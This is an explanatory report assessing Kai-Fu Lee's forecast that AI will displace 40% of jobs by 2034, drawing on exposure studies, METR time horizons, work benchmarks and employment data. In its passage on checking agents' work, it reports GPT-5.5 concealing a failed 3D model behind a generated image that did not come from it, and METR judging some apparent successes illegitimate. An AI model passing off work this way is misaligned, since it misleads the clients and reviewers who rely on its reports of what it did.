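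Acemoglu calculated the 5% as a share of tasks, but it is also starting to be cited as a share of jobs. In October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, cited it as the share of human work that AI would replace within ten years. In February he had told the *Financial Times* that AI would automate most of the tasks in white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months, and in June he explained that he meant tasks, not whole jobs. His two forecasts are compatible if the 5% refers to jobs, but Acemoglu's forecast for tasks is far lower than Suleyman's.

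### What it would take to reach 40%

Acemoglu's inputs date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could carry out long tasks on their own. Eloundou's raters put the exposed share at around half, but to do so they had to imagine extra software of this kind. Now that such software exists, 50% is a better input than Acemoglu's 20%.

The share of exposed tasks worth automating is harder to update, because nobody has repeated the vision studies for language models. A language model's developer spreads the cost of training across all its customers, which suggests a figure closer to the 88% for shared systems. But each customer still has to connect the model to its own records, test it and check its work. Svanberg and colleagues considered a case in which data and computing were free and a firm paid only for minimal engineering. Automation was still worthwhile for no more than 49% of the pay for vision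 tasks, because so many firms have only a little of each task. Agents that write software should reduce the engineering cost, so the figure for language models may well lie between 49% and 88%.

The table applies Acemoglu's multiplication to a range of inputs. The bottom row uses a prediction, probably Lee's, that AI will be able to complete 90% of human tasks by 2028 or 2029.

| Share of tasks exposed | If 23% are worth automating | If 49% are | If 88% are | Share needed to reach 40% |
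|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6% | 9.8% | 17.6% | Impossible |
| 50% | 11.5% | 24.5% | 44% | 80% |
| 90% | 20.7% | 44.1% | 79.2% | 44% |

If 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, as Acemoglu estimates, AI could not reach Lee's 40% however cheap it became. If 50% are exposed, four-fifths of those would have to be worth automating, which is near the top of the plausible range. If 90% are exposed, less than half would be enough, but an exposed share that high must include a lot of physical work, so it would require capable, affordable robots as well as better language models.

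The totals in the table are shares of tasks. Multiplying them by the proportion of time that AI saves on each task gives the share of working hours freed. If AI halves the time each task takes, the 44% in the middle row becomes 22% of working hours. If half of all tasks are exposed and 88% of those are worth automating, AI would have to save about 91% of the time on each of those tasks to free 40% of hours.

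Savings that large are expensive for a single firm to achieve. Li and colleagues modelled how much human work an image-sorting system replaces as its developer spends more on data and training. In their model, a small system sorting images into two categories, such as "damaged" and "undamaged", replaced 80% of the work, and a larger one replaced 91%. With 500 categories, the figures were 35% and 75%. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the one before, so a firm will often automate only part of the work and pay people to do the rest.

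Li and colleagues conclude that people and AI will often go on sharing tasks in the long run. Their results support this much better when each firm has its own system than when firms share one. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation is the cheapest choice for tasks that account for 95.8% of the pay for vision work. If language models follow the same pattern, the savings per task could be nearly total, and Lee's 40% looks much more attainable. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would share systems on this scale soon. Sellers have to win over each firm separately, and firms may be unwilling to hand over the data that a shared system needs.

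A job can also be harder to automate than its separate tasks. Acemoglu has argued that many jobs require people to juggle a lot of tasks and that agents struggle to move smoothly between them, according to an automated summary of his views by PulseAugur. An agent that can do each of a clerk's tasks separately may still fail to connect an angry phone call to the invoice it is processing. The exposed share of the clerk's tasks would then be 100%, but the job would not yet be technically automatable.

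### From a percentage to lost jobs

An estimate of exposure can help identify the occupations where displacement is most likely, but Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their 9% estimate as a forecast of job losses. One of their reasons is that workers can switch to tasks that machines do badly.

Economists can also try to model directly how AI's abilities affect employment. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, assume that AI improves by learning from the people who use it at work. This makes those people more productive, but it also gives their employers more chances to replace them. Whenever such a chance comes up, the employer and the worker renegotiate pay, and AI takes over the job if no wage suits both. Displaced workers then take time to find new jobs.

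In the model, with numbers chosen to fit the United States, employment falls by 23% in the long run, and about half of the fall comes in the first five years. This figure is unrelated to the 23% of vision pay. Because the model includes displaced workers who find new jobs, the 23% is a net loss, and the number displaced along the way would be larger. But if replacing workers costs more, or employers have more bargaining power over wages, the model can also produce an outcome in which AI keeps improving and employment rises slightly.

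The 23% depends on a doubtful assumption in Wang and Wong's model, that AI gets worse over time unless enough people are at work for it to learn from. In the model, employment settles at the level where this learning just offsets the deterioration. But real developers can also improve their systems without learning from workers on the job, so employment might not settle at that level.

Exposure is an upper limit on one-to-one replacement, because AI can't displace people from work it is unable to do. That limit doesn't apply to industry-level disruption of the kind the lending app caused. If many industries change in that way, displacement could exceed even a correct estimate of the jobs that AI can do.

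## How fast language models and agents have advanced

Estimates of exposure depend on how capable AI is, and Lee raised his forecast only because language models and agents had improved faster than he predicted. He explained his earlier predictions most fully in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2018, three months before *60 Minutes* broadcast the 40% figure.

### What Lee expected in 2018

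Lee said deep learning needed a huge amount of data from a single domain and a goal that a computer could score. He expected companies to apply this one algorithm to industry after industry, much as people had kept finding new uses for electricity.

Lee thought another breakthrough as big as deep learning was "possible" within ten years, but he didn't know how likely it was. He was "pretty confident" that AI would not reach human intelligence within 20 years (before 2038). He also said AI could not do strategic work, because strategy draws on too many domains at once.

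Language models are built mostly the way Lee described. They are deep learning systems that learn from a huge amount of data, and they start with a goal that a computer can score, predicting the next word in a text. But the text comes from books, websites and computer programs on almost every subject, and to predict the next line of both a tax return and a love letter, a model has to learn something about each. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, so that anyone can give it a new kind of work by describing the work in words. To get a new kind of work from the lending app, its developers would have had to collect a new set of examples and train another system.

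Agents followed fairly directly from language models, because people can control most software through text. A model that writes commands and code can search a ledger, run a calculation and send an email.

These advances all built on deep learning. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, the year before Lee's talk. Lee underestimated how much more deep learning could do. His point about goals that a computer can score has held up better, since developers now train models heavily on problems whose answers software can check, for example by testing whether a program runs correctly.

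### Time horizons

Lee gave no rate of progress in 2018, so any estimate of it must come from other people's measurements. The best known is the *time horizon*, from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a collection of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For the other tasks it relies on estimates or on times from quality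 checks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and *β* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes them much sooner. The agent's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

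Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026. It also reports that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, the horizon would reach 24 hours in June and 48 hours, more than a normal working week, by early November. It would grow about sevenfold in a year.

METR can't confirm the 48-hour figure, because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that measurement is becoming more difficult.

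The longer record is more useful for judging Lee's 2019 forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. At that rate, the time horizon doubles 13 times in seven years, an increase of about 8,000 times. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, so the trend implies a horizon of about five seconds in February 2019, the month after the *60 Minutes* interview.

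It is less certain how much progress has sped up since then. For models released from 2023 onwards, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's original tasks and 131 days on a larger set. Both are shorter than 196 days, but much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of tasks.

People who followed these measurements closely were also too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster describes predicting that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. That prediction allowed for some recent acceleration, but Opus 4.6 had reached half that length by February.

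### Tests built from paid work

METR's tasks mostly involve computing, while Lee's forecast covers every kind of job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three newer tests that use a wider range of work.

OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. People in these occupations do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment maker. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Expert judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%.

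The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, including design, architecture, data analysis and video animation, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some much longer projects raised the average to 29 hours and about $600. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

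APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests AI agents on tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The files for each task include irrelevant ones. An AI model grades the results against a list of required facts.

| Test | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% | – |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% | 75.5% (September 2026) |
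| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% | 41.3% (November 2026) |

In the same month, the best models matched professionals on about 75% of GDPval tasks and 4% of Remote Labor Index projects. These results lead to very different estimates of how close AI was to doing people's jobs. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to the Remote Labor Index's longer projects and to the models' weakness with images, video and 3D design, which make up much of that index.

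They expected the Remote Labor Index to be the last of the three that AI would master. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 in July 2026, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports 41.3% for its successor, Fable 5.2, in November. The top score therefore doubled about four times in a little over a year. It can double at most once more, because the maximum is 100%.

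Part of the rise came from better testing conditions. In the first round, agents had an hour for each project and lacked much of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But Opus 4.5 had already had more time and software, and it scored only 4%. Three models tested under similar conditions in July scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8%, though Fable 5 had three times the budget of the others. Better models probably account for most of the increase. The rise on APEX-Agents from 30% to 75.5%, the figure listed in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, is harder to interpret because Mercor has since released a new version of the test.

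The 41.3% is close to Lee's 40% only by coincidence. It is a share of freelance projects, most of them visual, that each came with a complete brief and all the necessary files. Few of the ten people in the accounts office have jobs made up of such projects.

A model can produce acceptable work and still be too expensive to use. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, counting the failures, compared with the $600 that clients paid on average. With the same budget and a 41.3% success rate, the cost would fall to about $360. A rise in the success rate can therefore quickly change which work is worth automating, even if the model's price stays the same.

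### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies were early users of their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (November 2026) gives a rate of 79% for monitoring the training of new models but 25% for writing the code that runs finished ones.

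METR's formula allows these figures to be compared with METR's own. If *β* is about 1, the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*). That value roughly fits recent models, some of which METR judged to have a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of three to four hours. A 23% success rate on a three-hour task then implies a time horizon of about 54 minutes, and 46% implies about two hours and 34 minutes. The horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every 140 days, close to METR's figure of 129 days.

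The horizon itself was much shorter on OpenAI's own research tasks, however, at less than three hours when METR had already estimated 16 hours or more on its test tasks. METR's timings come from people who are new to the task, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code and past experiments. This is probably one reason for the gap, because three hours of that researcher's work might take a newcomer far longer.

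The trend inside OpenAI is also uncertain because the researchers choose what to delegate. If they learned between March and October which tasks agents handle well, the success rate would have risen even without better models. If they began delegating harder tasks, the figures understate how much the models improved.

METR examined whether progress at Anthropic was speeding up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks with the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95%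 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the same progress would have taken about two years instead of one.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

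METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration by helping with the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. If better models help researchers build the next ones sooner, a forecast to 2034 could be too low even if it follows the trend since 2019.

### Untidy work

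Both METR's estimate for Anthropic and its time horizons mainly concern well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and an answer that software can check. Most jobs also include plenty of work that is less well specified. An accounts clerk may know that one customer always pays after a phone call and that another has an unwritten agreement with the manager. METR compares its agents to a new employee or a freelancer, who wouldn't know these things.

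METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when judges assessed the overall quality of the work instead of relying on automatic checks. For these reasons, it warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested AI agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to find the background information themselves, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it applies to employees. In February 2026, agents failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over. By October, the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That is fast progress, but someone would still need to finish the work. The next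 month, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

The length of a task can also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models finished some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Researchers call this pattern "jaggedness", which Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* as expert-level performance on many hard tasks alongside failure on others that most people find simple. Extrapolating a time horizon from programming to the whole economy is therefore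 risky, although METR has found similar growth rates in several other fields, from different starting levels.

Employers lose time to unreliable work even when most of it is good. Suppose the accounts office gives an agent ten tasks that would each take a clerk four hours, and the agent succeeds at eight. Nobody knows in advance which two are wrong, so a clerk has to check all ten. If each check takes an hour, checking takes ten hours and redoing the two failures takes eight, for a total of 18 hours instead of 40. If each check takes three hours, the total is 38 hours, and the office saves only two.

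Agents' work can be hard to check because it sometimes conceals failures. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not come from it. Only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed the mismatch. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3%. METR's reviewers also judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

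Reliability is improving too, though. The 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, and METR expects higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a *β* of 1, the 99% horizon is only about ten minutes. At 129 days per doubling, the 99% horizon would take about two years and four months, or between six and seven doublings, to reach 16 hours. Counting from May 2026, that would be September 2028, more than five years before the end of the 15-year period in Lee's 2019 forecast. This is a long extrapolation from a curve that METR has not been able to test at 99%, and it applies only to tidy software tasks. But it suggests that today's unreliability is a weak reason to expect Lee to be wrong about 2034.

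Brand and Burnham think even a perfect score on the three tests they compared would not mean AI could replace whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do. The effect on employment would then depend on how many people the remaining work requires.

### Faster than which prediction?

Lee is right that AI has advanced faster than he expected in 2018. He described a technology that would need a new system for each domain, but eight years later a single model can write software, prepare quotations and complete a good share of freelance design projects. He never said how fast he expected AI to improve, so we can't calculate how much faster it advanced.

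His prediction about human intelligence covers the years up to 2038, and Epoch's results suggest that AI has not yet reached that level in ordinary office work. But if the February 2026 prediction about AI completing 90% of human tasks was his, he now expects something close to human intelligence about ten years sooner than he thought possible in 2018.

The same evidence doesn't justify raising the 40% by any particular amount. When Lee first gave that figure on *60 Minutes*, he was talking about driving, shops and restaurants, and hardly any of the tests here involve physical work. Faster progress in language models and agents is a good reason to raise his estimate for people who work at computers. The estimate for drivers, cooks and cashiers depends on how quickly robots and driverless vehicles have improved, and Lee did not say that they had also improved faster than he predicted.

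## Which work Lee expects AI to take and which he expects people to keep

In 2018 and 2019 Lee expected AI to take repetitive work. BigDATAwire's *AI to Displace 40% of World's Jobs, Predicts 'Oracle of AI'* (2019) quotes him telling *60 Minutes* that this meant "not just blue collar work but a lot of white collar work". The examples he gave IEEE Spectrum were truck-driving, telemarketing, dishwashing, fruit picking and assembly-line work. He thought people would keep work that required them to "conceptualize, strategize, create".

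In December 2026 Lee said the work most at risk was "pretty much left brain things". Ganglani explains this as analytical work, brainstorming and strategy, and adds "a lot of execution", presumably meaning carrying out other people's decisions. Four months earlier, at the launch of his Chinese book, Lee had said there was still plenty of work in physical jobs because robots were far behind AI models, according to Beijing Daily.

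| Work | Lee's view, 2017 to 2019 | Lee's view, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and brainstorming | People keep strategy | Most at risk |
| Driving | AI disrupts it within 15 to 25 years | Not on his lists |
| Assembly lines | AI takes it | AI takes it |
| Other manual work | AI takes dishwashing and fruit picking | Still plenty of jobs |
| Plumbing | Likely to remain | Hard to replace for 5 to 10 years |
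| Invention and art | People keep it | People keep invention |
| Nursing and teaching | People keep it | People keep it |
| Sales | AI takes telemarketing | People keep selling face to face |
| Directing AI workers | Not on his lists | "The most important job category in the company" |

Much of the list is the same as before, including plumbers. In PBS's *Kai-Fu Lee on the Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Lee said that many plumbers might remain because AI couldn't cope with such varied surroundings. The big change is that strategy has moved from safe to threatened, while some manual work now looks safer than it did.

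One of these changes raises his total and the other lowers it. Suppose that, of the 40 jobs in every 100 that he thought AI could do by 2034, 25 were physical and 15 were at desks. If robots can't do ten of the physical jobs by then, AI has to do ten more desk jobs to get back to 40. Lee has explained why AI should be able to do more of the desk jobs, but he hasn't said how many physical jobs he would subtract for slow progress in robotics.

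Lee's lists of threatened work also overlap with his business interests. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2018 that his firm had funded companies automating assembly lines, dishwashing and fruit picking, three of his five examples of threatened work from that year. He now sells AI that advises chief executives, and his list of threatened work includes strategy.

### Strategy

Lee used to think strategy was safe because it draws on many domains at once. Language models can work across domains, so he had a good reason to change his mind.

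In July, Lee explained what AI strategy might look like in 澎湃新闻's *李开复：AI迈入决策时代，一号位主导推进AI将改善经营业绩表现* (2026). A single model tends to settle on an opinion and look for support for it, so Lee would have several agents play different members of a board or investment committee and argue about a decision. He thinks they will point out flaws that human colleagues would avoid mentioning out of friendship or deference to a superior. He probably counts brainstorming as "left brain" work because the agents propose and criticise options using what the company already knows.

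Lee said this while launching a 01.AI product, and he gave no figures on whether companies make better decisions with it. In his *People's Daily* article, he describes AI working through the possibilities and making recommendations, but leaves the final decision to a person.

That protects the person who decides much better than the people who prepare the decision. If a chief executive has a strategy team of 12 who gather figures, write proposals and check them for flaws, AI could take over most of the team's work while leaving the chief executive's work unchanged. The same reasoning weakens one of Lee's earlier examples. In *10 jobs that are safe in an AI world*, Lee (2018) wrote that top criminal defence lawyers had nothing to fear, partly because they reason across domains. They still have to win a client's trust and persuade a jury, but the junior lawyers who research their cases have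 less protection.

### Invention

According to Lee, AI still has no "right brain". He uses the term as shorthand; the idea that people reason with the left half of the brain and create with the right is more folklore than neuroscience. He told the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 in August that the right brain stands for empathy, taste and vision, and lets people do things that data can't predict. He gave the iPhone, reusable rockets and ChatGPT as examples, arguing that an AI model could not have come up with them because no data suggested they were worth trying.

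Lee made a broader claim in 2018, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI could not create at all. He said it "won't invent a new drug" and could only imitate existing styles of painting.

The 2018 claim is very hard to reconcile with mathematical results from 2026. One result concerns how many pairs of points on a flat sheet of paper can be exactly one centimetre apart. Nine points spaced a centimetre apart in a row make eight such pairs, while nine points in a three-by-three grid with the same spacing make 12. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangements, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

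Another result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables meets a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, and computer scientists widely assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases had to grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input.

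In both cases, experts expected the wrong answer. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove Erdős right, and many results in computer science depended on 3-SAT being hard. A system that could only imitate existing writing would have been unlikely to find either answer.

Lee could reply that people had chosen the questions. Erdős posed his 80 years ago, and a mathematician can check a proof. Nobody had asked Apple to invent the iPhone, and Apple could only find out whether it was a good idea by building it and trying to sell it. Proving a theorem tests whether AI can find an answer, but Lee's examples are mostly about choosing a goal. So he could still be right that AI is bad at deciding what is worth making.

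This hardly affects the 40% forecast, because very few people earn a living by inventing things like the iPhone. Most illustrators, copywriters and film crews work in established styles for clients who tell them what to make. The World Economic Forum (2017) quotes Lee as saying "Art and beauty is very hard to replicate with AI" and suggesting that some people switch to the humanities and liberal arts. But the studios that now make short video dramas with AI needed it only to make the usual kind of film cheaply.

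### Driving and manual work

In a 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee guessed that self-driving cars might be 1% safer than human drivers at launch, 80% safer after five years and 90% safer after ten. He thought people probably wouldn't be allowed to drive fifteen years after launch.

The five-year figure has proved largely accurate. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Waymo reports that, through September 2025, its cars had about 80% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

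Displacement is much further behind. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, that is the work of about 4,000 drivers, in a country where millions of people drive for a living. But Waymo also said its yearly rides had more than tripled in 2025. Three more years of tripling would bring the total to the work of 108,000 drivers, so today's small number is a poor guide to 2034.

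For other manual work, Lee distinguishes closed settings from open ones. An assembly line is closed because the same part arrives in the same place every time. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*, and most of them repeat a fixed set of movements. A plumber's work is open because each home has different problems with its pipes. Lee told 澎湃新闻 that such jobs would be relatively hard to replace for the next five to ten years, which means until some time between 2031 and 2036. His 2019 forecast covers 15 years, so it ends within that period, in 2034.

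Robotaxis are a problem for this distinction, since a city street is among the most open workplaces. Companies dealt with the variety of street conditions by collecting enormous amounts of driving data, often with a person at the wheel. In Fortune (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, makes a similar argument about physical jobs in general. He expects these jobs to take longer to automate, but as companies deploy more robots, the robots will collect more data, and "eventually, it's going to happen."

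Plumbing robots would be harder to introduce than robotaxis. A car with a human driver can earn money while it collects data, but nobody will pay for a plumbing robot that causes water damage. Plumbing robots also need dexterous hands, which cars don't. Lee's estimate that plumbers will be safe for five to ten years seems reasonable, though that safety is temporary.

### Care and trust

Lee's most confident prediction is that people will keep jobs built on relationships. He told Beijing Daily that people would entrust their future, safety or children only to another person. He gave nurses, teachers and tour guides as examples, and he expected insurance and property sales to stay face to face for a long time.

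Lee expects AI to change even the jobs that people keep. In 2018 he estimated that routine work such as setting exams and drilling pronunciation took up 60% of a teacher's job, and he hoped teachers would spend the time they saved on mentoring. In that case, 60% of the job would be exposed to AI, but no teachers would be displaced. He expected doctors' work to change even more. In his IEEE Spectrum interview, he described a future in which AI makes the diagnosis and doctors rarely overrule it. Their role is to listen to patients and deliver the news kindly. Such doctors might need only four years of training, so there could be more of them at lower cost.

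At the Council on Foreign Relations, Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, questioned this view, pointing out that developers were already making counselling apps. Lee answered that the apps might suit very introverted people or those with something they didn't want to tell a human. But he doubted that they could help many patients, because a computer can't score whether a paranoid person feels more at ease the way it can score a loan default. He also said that chatbots could fail catastrophically, and that many people would reject AI counselling even if it worked. He expected these jobs to last for at least "a couple of decades", until about 2038.

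Developers have partly solved the scoring problem by asking people to rate a model's answers and training the model to produce answers that get high ratings. This teaches it to sound warm and attentive, although the answers people like don't always help them.

There is also some evidence that AI counselling can work. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group, and users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. But the trial compared Therabot with no treatment, so it can't show whether the chatbot is as good as a therapist.

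Lee was more clearly wrong about acceptance, at least among the young. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported the results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice, which is too many people to be explained by what Lee called "special needs".

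However, most teenagers who ask a chatbot about a quarrel would otherwise have asked a friend or nobody, so the chatbot isn't replacing a counsellor and no one loses a job. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI doesn't seem to have replaced their friends either. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI.

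Nursing and childcare are also protected because the work is physical, which Lee's argument about trust leaves out. A chatbot can't wash a patient or stop a toddler from running into the road. Sales jobs don't have this protection, and people already borrow through the lending app Lee funded without a loan officer.

### The person who answers for the AI

Lee expects people to keep taking responsibility for work inside companies. "AI has a fatal flaw, which is that it can't take accountability," he says in Ganglani's article. A company can dismiss a manager for a terrible decision, but it gains nothing by punishing software. Lee therefore wants every consequential task to have a person in charge who directs the AI workers and answers to management, the board and shareholders. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that he made the same point at an investment fair in September, saying that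 agents could identify risks and sort evidence but people had to bear responsibility for the final judgement.

His *People's Daily* article calls this person a "directly responsible individual". Each has a business target, works across departments, assigns tasks to large numbers of AI workers and takes full responsibility for the results. Lee thinks such people could make up 70% to 80% of a start-up's core team, and the start-up would have no surplus middle managers. Large traditional companies would begin by moving their best middle managers into the role.

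Because the team is very small, a share of 70% to 80% amounts to few jobs. If a start-up of ten people takes all the business of a company that employed 200, there are 190 fewer jobs, even if eight of the ten are directly responsible individuals.

Lee's picture of a company with 10,000 AI workers allows a rough estimate of how many people it would need. He doesn't say how many AI workers one person can direct. The answer depends on how many consequential decisions the AI workers make and how long a person needs to check each one. With an eight-hour day, the numbers are:

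| Consequential decisions per day | People needed at 10 minutes each | People needed at 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one per AI worker) | 208 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 (one per ten AI workers) | 21 | 125 |

If each AI worker does one person's job, the company keeps 0.2% to 12.5% as many people as the work used to require. The share could be lower, since an AI worker may do far more work than one person. But Lee talks of *adding* 10,000 AI workers, and a company that uses them for entirely new work creates these human jobs without displacing any of its own staff.

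The law rarely requires a person to check each decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. But a company may automate them if this is necessary for a contract or the customer explicitly consents, as long as the customer can ask for a person to review the result. If a lending app refuses 10,000 people and 2% of them ask for a review, its staff have to look at 200 cases. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but for most of them a person will only need to be able to monitor and stop the system, without approving every decision.

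Accountability also doesn't have to rest with a particular employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Lee is right that software can't take the blame, but the company can take it without employing anyone to watch the chatbot.

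A company may still want a person to check important decisions, and how much checking it pays for will depend largely on how much mistakes cost. Spending an hour on each decision is worthwhile when the penalties are heavy, but managers who face light penalties have more reason to approve whatever the AI recommends.

Even a conscientious manager may have less control than the job title suggests. *I thought I was in control* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes Xiankun Wu, head of the AI company Kuse, who spoke at the same Macau conference. "I thought it was me in charge," Wu said, before realising that AI's "cognitive influence has been everywhere". A manager in that position can still take the blame for a bad decision but is much less likely to prevent it.

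## What AI has done to employment so far

Two days after *Fortune* showed Lee's interview, the US government announced that unemployment had fallen to 4.0% in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Unemployment and the number of jobs can fall together because the two figures come from separate surveys, one of households and one of employers. The loss of 6,000 jobs is not statistically significant, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), puts the threshold for a monthly change in the employer survey at about 122,000. The revisions to earlier months are more worrying. They cut September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report*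 (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

Lee expects AI to take analytical work first, but there is little sign of that in the employment totals. Professional and business services, the sector that includes lawyers, accountants and consultants, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. Among people aged 25 and over, 2.6% of those with a degree were unemployed in October, compared with 3.4% of the whole age group. The information sector, which includes software publishing and the media, shrank, but only by about 33,000 jobs in three months.

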